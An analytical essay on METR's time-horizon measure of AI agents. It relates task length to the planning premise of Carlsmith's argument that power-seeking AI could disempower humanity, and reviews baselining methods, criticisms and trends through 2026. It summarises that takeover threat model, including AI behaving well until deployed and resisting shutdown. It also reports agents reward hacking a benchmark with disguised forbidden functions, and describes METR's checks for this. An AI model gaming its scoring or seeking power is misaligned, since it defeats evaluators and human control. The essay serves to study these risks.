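# Completable task length as a measure of planning ability in AI agents

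## The planning condition in the power-seeking argument, and why task length bears on it

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, taking an action, observing the result and then picking the next action. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It measures length by the time a human expert would need for them and calls the resulting figure a time horizon.

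According to the power-seeking argument, capable AI systems with goals their designers did not intend would seek power over humans, and might get it. The argument concerns systems that plan, because a system has to look ahead to find out that power would help it. Task length is relevant because agents that can complete longer and longer tasks may be getting better at planning, though the improvement may be in something narrower.

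### Carlsmith's argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. First, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. Second, people will have strong incentives to build and deploy them. Third, it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power in these ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

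Each premise assumes the ones before it. Carlsmith put the probability that all of them are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He gave the first premise alone about 65%.

Planning enters in the first premise, as one of the three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. A program that broke into computers better than any human hacker would qualify, even if it worked by recognising patterns and never planned.
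- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies, since it looks ahead through possible moves for ones that lead to a win.
- **Strategic awareness.** The models that the system plans with represent, fairly accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. AlphaGo fails here because its models end at the edge of the board. A system that could work out what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a person could, and that used the answer in its plans, would pass.

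### What the planning condition asks for

Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Her objective is to be in San Francisco. She has a model of the world, in which buying a ticket gets her a seat on a plane and oversleeping makes her miss the flight. She chose her plan because her model predicts that it will get her there, and she executes it by buying the ticket, checking the departure time and getting up early to pack.

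A system that lacks any of these does not meet the condition. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature, but it does nothing close to consulting a model and choosing among plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it chose its output to promote some objective of its own. Carlsmith left other cases undecided. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex strategies over long stretches of play, but he considered it an open question whether it represents the long-term consequences of its moves at all.

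To meet Carlsmith's condition, a system must behave enough like a planner that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. The condition sets no requirement on the system's internal mechanism, so behaviour, including performance on tasks, is the right sort of evidence. Carlsmith did not assume that it would be easy to tell from such evidence whether a given system plans.

The definition also does not specify a minimum length, a success rate or a domain. A system can meet it by planning towards a single action, or by planning only while doing a task someone gives it, and needs no long-term objectives. A system whose plans usually fail still counts as a planner. MuZero, which learns a model of a board game or an Atari game and plans within it, meets the condition even though it can do nothing else.

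The planning condition alone is easy to meet, and game-playing programs had met it before Carlsmith wrote. His argument also requires the other two properties, which concern the ability to do tasks that matter in the real world and models broad enough to represent that world. Length is relevant because of the objectives a system plans towards. Carlsmith worries most about systems with long-term objectives, since these leave more time to gain and use power and can give a system reason to accept short-term disadvantages, such as having to behave well for long enough to be deployed. He adds that a very capable system may be able to do a lot of harm in a short time.

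The argument also depends on how strong the planning is. It predicts that a system will seek power if it plans towards a bad objective, power would help, and its models of the world are good enough for it to recognize this. Carlsmith thought this prediction was one of the places where his reasoning was most likely to mislead. Loose or weak planning might not support it, and it is easy to slide between a weak sense of "planning" and a strong one. He also noted that similarity to human planning is a matter of degree. Asking whether an AI system plans at all is therefore less useful than asking how far ahead it can plan, how reliably and about what, which requires a graded measure.

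### Why METR proposed task length

Carlsmith offered no scale of this kind, and neither did ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems usually scored by the share a model gets right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, listed drawbacks of relying on such scores. The test problems are often artificial, and designers often pick them because current models get them wrong, which skews the comparison with humans. Models also reach the top of each benchmark faster and faster, and benchmarks share no common unit, so there was no meaningful way to compare GPT-2 (2019) with Claude 3.7 (2025).

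Benchmark scores had also become a poor guide to how useful models were. In early 2025 the best models beat experts on most exam-style problems but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps. On that view, agents fail at tasks with many steps that have to fit together, and the time a person needs for a task is a rough proxy for the number of steps.

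METR could have picked another scale. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested several to Rein, one of the paper's authors: a difficulty rating from one to ten, the years of education a task requires, or the share of people who succeed at it. Rein expected the first and last to track expertise, which existing benchmarks already covered. METR instead times people who already have the relevant expertise. Rein thought that factoring out expertise might bring the measure "closer to something like agency more broadly", though he was careful not to over-claim. He would have liked to count the actions a task requires, but found that very hard to define. METR had not tested every alternative.

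Filan raised a good objection to measuring difficulty by time. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes most people a couple of minutes, and solving an easy differential equation takes about as long for someone who has learned how. The equation is in some sense clearly harder, but a time-based scale rates the two about the same. Rein replied that this was more or less the intention, because models were already strong on problems that take people years of study but still failed at errands. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to measure agency, but a time horizon still leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by difficulty.

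Human time has another flaw as a measure. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), praised it for putting very different kinds of task on a common scale, but pointed out that AI systems can fail at some things people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and can quickly do some things that would take a person an extremely long time. Human time therefore cannot account for every gain in AI capability.

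Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of measuring AI by task length to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 described a "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working hours for the task. They found similar concepts in two reports from 2020, Ajeya Cotra's on when transformative AI might arrive and Carlsmith's on the computing power needed to match a human brain.

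METR did not build the time horizon to test Carlsmith's premise, so using it to judge planning in his sense gives it a second purpose. METR's main worry, as Rein told AXRP, is that AI systems will take over much of the work of AI research and speed it up sharply. This worry is one reason the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still presented METR's latest results as evidence on the acceleration of AI research.

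### What a time horizon is

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. At the 50% horizon, that rate is one half. METR estimates horizons by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured. It could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

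The tasks in the original study included picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a human three seconds, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes eight hours. These times are for a skilled person who is new to the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, compares this person to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

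METR always tests a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools. The scaffold shows the model its instructions and the current state of its computer, the model reasons and chooses an action, the scaffold carries the action out, and the cycle repeats. A time horizon therefore describes the combination of model and scaffold. This fits Carlsmith's definition well enough, since he allowed that a system can plan even if none of its parts does. His example was an automated chief executive in which one program generates plans, another predicts their earnings, a third checks that they are legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into sub-tasks.

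People often misread the measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes this to the complexity of what METR's plot measures.

A five-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for five hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. Long runs can also indicate poor performance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. The same paper describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions had any effect outside the agent, one renaming an account and the other sending a message to the wrong person. In Vending-Bench, a test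 in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business, runs can exceed 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) even though each decision is simple.

METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could do them in parallel without talking to each other. Searching ten million words for a few hidden phrases is also a short task, because the text can be divided up in the same way. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

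Carlsmith also uses the phrase "time horizon", but to mean how far into the future an objective reaches. This can be completely different from the length of task an agent can complete. An agent might finish a task that takes people a month and have no objective that extends beyond the end of that task.

The debugging example shows why task length looks relevant to planning. Work that can't be split up seems to require an agent to keep track of a goal, revise its picture of the situation and choose its next step accordingly. But Carlsmith warned against this kind of inference. People have often claimed that an AI system will need some ability because humans use it for the same task, and he judged the track record of such claims to be "quite poor". The evidence on time horizons therefore has to show whether an agent with a longer horizon does more of the planning that Carlsmith's first premise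 requires, or completes longer tasks in some other way.

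## Timed trials: how human and AI attempts yield a time horizon

The curve used to calculate a time horizon is based on two sets of attempts at the same tasks. Skilled people first make timed attempts at each task, which give it a human time, and an AI agent then tries each task several times.

### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. The other 66, known as SWAA, are single steps of a developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these short tasks to measure early models such as GPT-3, which failed everything in the other two collections.

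| Human time | Source | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | SWAA | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | HCAST | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | RE-Bench | Restore a language model with shuffled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words |

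An HCAST task consists of instructions (usually no longer than a few paragraphs), some starting files, and a program that scores the result. A person or an agent can complete the whole task by typing commands. Because the program scores only what the agent produced, a time horizon shows that the agent completed tasks but not whether it planned its solutions or found them after many tries.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks: 66 short ones, 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. None is longer than 30 hours.

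### The baseliners

The baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench were contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Baseliners succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and 236 of 249 attempts on the short tasks succeeded.

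Nathan Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph*, an essay that criticises the measure, that METR paid its HCAST baseliners $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. One bonus, for completing the task, was half the hourly rate times the average time that all baseliners spent on it. Another, for beating everyone else's time, was the full hourly rate times that average. On a task that took two hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would get an extra $80 for completing it and another $160 for being the fastest.

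The other tasks were timed differently. METR employees did the short ones in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds seconds or even tens of seconds, too much for a two-second task. On RE-Bench, baseliners had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, so the length of these tasks is set in advance. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

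When several baseliners completed a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. Times of one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better, since a few people always take very long. METR (2026) estimated in a January note on the measure's limitations that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

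Failed attempts do not count towards a task's human time. Many baseliners failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of expertise in the field. The pay also rewarded people who gave up early and moved on to a more promising task. But leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed a long time are more likely to drop out. Kwa and colleagues expected this bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. When they applied their method to the baseliners as if these were an AI model, they got a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, which they thought was artificially low, even though METR would pay for up to eight hours per task.

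METR had no usable human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated them from informal test runs and similar tasks. The post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how rough these estimates could be. The contributor had to recruit a tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

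### The agent's attempts

Before testing a model, METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks. The agent then gets the same instructions and tools as the baseliners. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task. METR now does six runs, each with a limit on time and tokens.

For OpenAI's o1, METR used a more elaborate scaffold than the basic loop. At each step the model wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and rated all six twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the best average rating. METR's software therefore prompted some of the planning behind o1's results, which matters if a horizon is used as evidence of a model's own planning.

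Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark, which on HCAST is the same target it gave the baseliners. METR also checks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and decide whether to change the score.

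Automatic scoring alone would miss some cheating. One RE-Bench task requires agents to build a language model without certain operations, such as division. In the original study, agents sometimes used forbidden functions in roundabout ways that the scoring software could not detect. Kwa and colleagues judged that this cheating did not meaningfully affect their results.

### The curve

METR fits the following curve separately for each agent:

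p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so p is one half whatever the slope. METR picks the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. To give less weight to tasks that closely resemble others, such as crosswords of different sizes, it weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n.

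For example, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as quoted by LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Since p is 80% when (t/h)^b equals one quarter, b is ln 4 divided by ln(137/25), or about 0.815.

On a 30-minute task, (30/137)^0.815 is about 0.29, so p is 1/1.29, or 78%. On an eight-hour task, (480/137)^0.815 is about 2.78, so p is 1/3.78, or 26%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.76, which is a gentle slope. An agent with the same 50% horizon and a slope of 3 would succeed 99% of the time on the 30-minute task and 2% of the time on the eight-hour one. GPT-5 therefore fails fairly often on tasks much shorter than its 137-minute horizon and still completes some that are much longer.

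These percentages are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a particular task hard for an agent is evidently not reflected in how long it takes people.

To show how uncertain a horizon is, METR randomly resamples its data thousands of times, first by task family, then by task, then by run, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons. The human times stay fixed. In a March 2026 note, METR also described a fitting mistake in which a penalty term made the curves too shallow. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

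### Whose time counts

The new hire or freelance contractor whom METR advises readers to picture can be far slower than an insider. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of METR's own code repositories. They recorded how long the code's maintainers took to resolve them and had outside baseliners try them too. One issue described two unrelated jobs, so they split it. Four of the resulting six jobs have times for both groups:

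| Job | Maintainer | Baseliner | Baseliner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

Maintainers graded the work as they would a colleague's. A score of 1 meant they could add it to the code unchanged, 0.75 meant it had small flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed changes first. The baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and their work was sometimes worse.

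The agents' results fitted the baseliners' times much better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 involves adding simple comments to ten Python files. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never completed it in about 30 runs, which is odd for a five-minute task but less so for one that takes a newcomer an hour and a half. However, baseliners often struggled because they did not know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

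Taken at face value, the ratios imply that a five-hour horizon equals 17 minutes to an hour of a maintainer's work. Four jobs from a single repository are weak evidence for this, and the gap may be smaller on longer tasks. The 20-minute job had the lowest of the four ratios.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues timed baseliners on six of these issues. Four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. In this small sample, knowing the code saves most of the time needed for a short task but little of the time needed for a long one.

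### How accurate the human times are

Completion times vary widely even among people who start with the same knowledge. In its March 2026 note, METR compared baseliners who had completed the same task and concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, 80% fall within a factor of four, which METR could check on tasks that a baseliner later completed. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of three attempts should fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time.

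"True length" here means what METR's baseliners would take on average, so the calculation does not pick up any error that they all share.

Random errors of this size can still bias a horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be those where chance pushed the time up, so METR probably overestimates the lengths of its longest tasks and therefore the 50% horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR first capped every task at eight hours, which reduced recent horizons by 10 to 15%. It also added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR roughly estimated that correcting for the noise would reduce the best models' horizons by 30%, but it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. The noise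 made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

Short tasks have a different flaw, which is that human time is a weaker proxy for the number of steps in them. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to set up port forwarding.

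It may also help explain a result in Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though outside that range it rises roughly as METR assumes. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

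*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on LessWrong on 29 November, tested how much such errors affect the trend by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. It allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only one or two people had completed, and tasks that nobody had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. An error in all the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

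Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves, because an error shared by all tasks cancels out. If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length does not cancel, but its effect is limited because the tasks vary so widely in length. In its January note, METR put that range at a factor of about 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings. If the error grew steadily until METR was overestimating the longest tasks threefold relative to the shortest, the true range would be 11.7 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 14% longer than METR thought.

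This reassurance applies to the long-run trend. Horizons cover a much smaller range over a year or two, so errors in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks can distort the measured trend more. The January note acknowledges this problem, which Tom Cunningham of METR raised. Most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so if METR has systematically misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

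The estimates used to matter less. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reran the original analysis without the tasks whose human times were estimated and found almost no change in the trend, perhaps because most of those tasks were so hard that no agent had completed them. It warned that this might not last. By March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the suite had few very long tasks and more of their human times were guesses. METR's methods page now labels TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

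Collecting better data at this length would take a lot of human time. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human baselines in the original study took.

### Witkin's objections

Witkin thinks the human times are too poor to support any conclusion about the speed of AI progress. Witkin estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per HCAST task, many by the same people, whom it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin argues that such a sample cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone the "humans" in METR's announcements.

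METR did not comment on the essay before it appeared, but it has addressed most of these points elsewhere. It does not claim that its baseliners are typical. In the January note, METR said that top engineers would be faster, that different conventions for human times could shift horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that consistency mattered most. Cost was one reason for the small sample. One of the paper's authors told the task contributor that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining and had made the fewest tasks it could to get acceptable error bars.

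Witkin also objects that hourly pay gave baseliners a reason to work slowly. Only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so most would have earned more by taking their time. Kwa and colleagues had the opposite worry, that people would guess or give up too soon to get to the next task. If another task was always waiting, with its own completion bonus, baseliners gained much less from working slowly than Witkin supposes. Neither side has tested this by timing people under a different pay scheme.

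The complaint about context is better founded. Witkin cites METR's comparison with its own maintainers as evidence that the human times are inflated. They are inflated if the question is whether AI could replace an engineer who knows the code, and METR itself says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. But a newcomer's time seems the fairer standard for judging planning, since the agent also has to find its way around an unfamiliar project.

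Witkin's most important argument is that errors in the human times may distort the slope of METR's graph. Readers of an earlier version had replied that such errors would change only the graph's scale, but Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. Specialists might do the "long" tasks much faster than METR's baseliners did, while the short tasks cannot get much shorter, so the true doubling time would be longer than METR reports. This worry is reasonable, but the limited evidence points the other way. In both of Kwa and colleagues' comparisons, the baseliners lost the most time on the short tasks. Correcting for that would widen the range of task lengths and shorten the doubling time.

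Public tasks are another possible source of uneven error, because models may have seen the answers in training. Witkin could check 35 of the 46 HCAST families in the original study and found that 21 contained problems or solutions that were available online. In its March note, METR estimated that about 15% of TH1.1 tasks had public solutions and recalculated horizons without those tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because it had done so well on the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop just showed how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

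Witkin correctly notes that METR's published intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times. Witkin expected that including it would make the intervals enormous, but ErnestScribbler found that it widens the intervals for horizons by 14%. Kwa and colleagues had also checked their forecast by multiplying every task's length by a random factor, and the forecast changed little. Neither calculation can show how METR's baseliners differ from other engineers, so Witkin's point about the sample still holds.

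In the comments at Transformer, which published the essay, a reader replied that the graph must contain some information. The reader suggested that Witkin predict how long a group chosen and paid differently would take, so that someone could test the prediction. Witkin said this was worth considering but maintained that the graph should not change anyone's mind, except perhaps someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering. That is too strong, because the doubling time changes little when the human times change.

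METR tried to match baseliners to suitable tasks, and may have given the harder ones to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons are growing faster than METR's figures indicate. ErnestScribbler could not check this without knowing who attempted which task, and has asked METR for the data.

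## The measured trend from 2019 to late 2026

GPT-2, the leading model of 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. By November 2026, the best models had reached about 40 hours, a working week. The horizon doubled roughly 16 times in under eight years, and the later doublings came faster.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | Original suite |
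| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes | Original suite |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (when METR added it) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | TH1.1 |
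| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 (METR's update) | About a work week | – | TH1.1 with TH2 |

In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) took the GPT-6 Astra figure from The Information, a news site, and gave it only as a round number.

The table combines results from different task suites, and a model's horizon depends on the tasks. GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, and the same model scored 3 hours 34 minutes when METR tested it on TH1.1 in January 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a correction in March changed the second figure to around three hours. Differences of this size are small compared with the growth since 2019, but they are as large as the gap between one leading model and the next.

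### How the doubling time fell

METR's 2025 paper estimated that horizons double about every seven months, or grow a little more than threefold a year. Later models beat that pace. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The same post recalled an argument for much faster progress, in which a big expansion of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

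The change of suite in January 2026 made the trend look steeper again. METR published doubling times for both suites over three periods:

| Models included | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (with the original figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

These figures separate progress in the models from changes in the tasks. On the original suite, with no new tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the fit includes only models from 2024 onwards, so horizons were growing about 1.8 times as fast. Switching to TH1.1 shortens the doubling time by about a fifth in both later periods.

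The often-quoted "four months" is the 131-day figure. Slightly more than half of the drop from 196 days to 131 comes from the new tasks, and the rest from leaving out models older than 2023. Part of the drop from seven months to four therefore reflects a change in METR's test rather than faster AI progress. The intervals for the two estimates from 2023 onwards also overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the original suite and 107 to 161 on TH1.1.

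The new suite changed the trend because it lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks. It also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or agents could easily cheat. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, as naturally happens when a suite is updated without rigid rules for which tasks to include.

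METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did significantly worse in Inspect, with o3's horizon falling from 94 minutes to 78. The other three models' scores did not differ significantly. On the new suite, METR compared three models and found nearly the same horizons in both systems, so most of the change came from the new tasks.

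Part of the growth since 2023 also came between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian's re-analysis found that tasks hardly get harder for AI. Fithian suggests that a rise from 4 minutes to 15 may therefore be quite a small improvement. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1's was about 40 in December 2024, so models crossed almost all of this range in those two years. The later rise from one hour to twelve was outside it. Fithian does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

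### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. By early 2026, it was running short of tasks that agents failed. When an ordinary benchmark has this problem, scores bunch together near the maximum. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. A time horizon has no maximum score. Lee explains that its uncertainty interval widens instead, because nothing in the data limits how high the horizon could be.

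The problem first became clear with Claude Opus 4.6. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's horizon to about 8 hours or about 20 hours.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected the fitting mistake described earlier, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. The mistake had made the fitted curve too flat. Because Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the tasks in the suite, the flatter curve fell to 50% at a longer task length. The same mistake had tended to lower the horizons of weak models, so it also exaggerated the growth in horizons.

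Failures on easy tasks can distort the result in a similar way. In its March note, METR changed the data to count Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve gives a strong model a very high chance of completing a very short task, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks.

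METR tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length, and the reasonable ones gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A simple one, in which all models share the same slope, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Fithian confirmed that it predicts better than METR's standard method, and improved the predictions further by also letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length.

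The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of four RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5 had failed one of them every time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On the other three, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. These are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so the model's figure is best treated as a lower bound, though its interval extends below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6. METR listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it does not present its measurements as a complete record of the most capable models.

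Saturation makes the size of the recent gains uncertain, but not their direction. Lee pointed out in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. The acceleration in METR's January figures is better supported, because it already appears in the original suite's results for models that the suite could still measure.

### The TH2 suite

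METR responded on 20 November 2026 with a set of much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues combined TH1.1 with TH2, raising the measurement ceiling to about 200 hours, or five working weeks. The update also included human-graded, open-ended tasks that require judgment.

Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 200-hour task would cost $10,000, and three attempts would cost up to a fifth of what METR spent on human baselines for its original study. Money might not be enough. Lee doubted that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to give up several weeks, since a lot of them would have to leave their jobs.

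METR therefore has few formal baselines for TH2, and most of the human times are estimates, as Faisal notes. TH1.1 already had this problem, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. For tasks that take 100 or 200 hours, METR also has far fewer completed attempts to check its estimates against.

The combined suites give a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9. At the central estimate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, and the interval corresponds to a range from about fivefold to more than fiftyfold.

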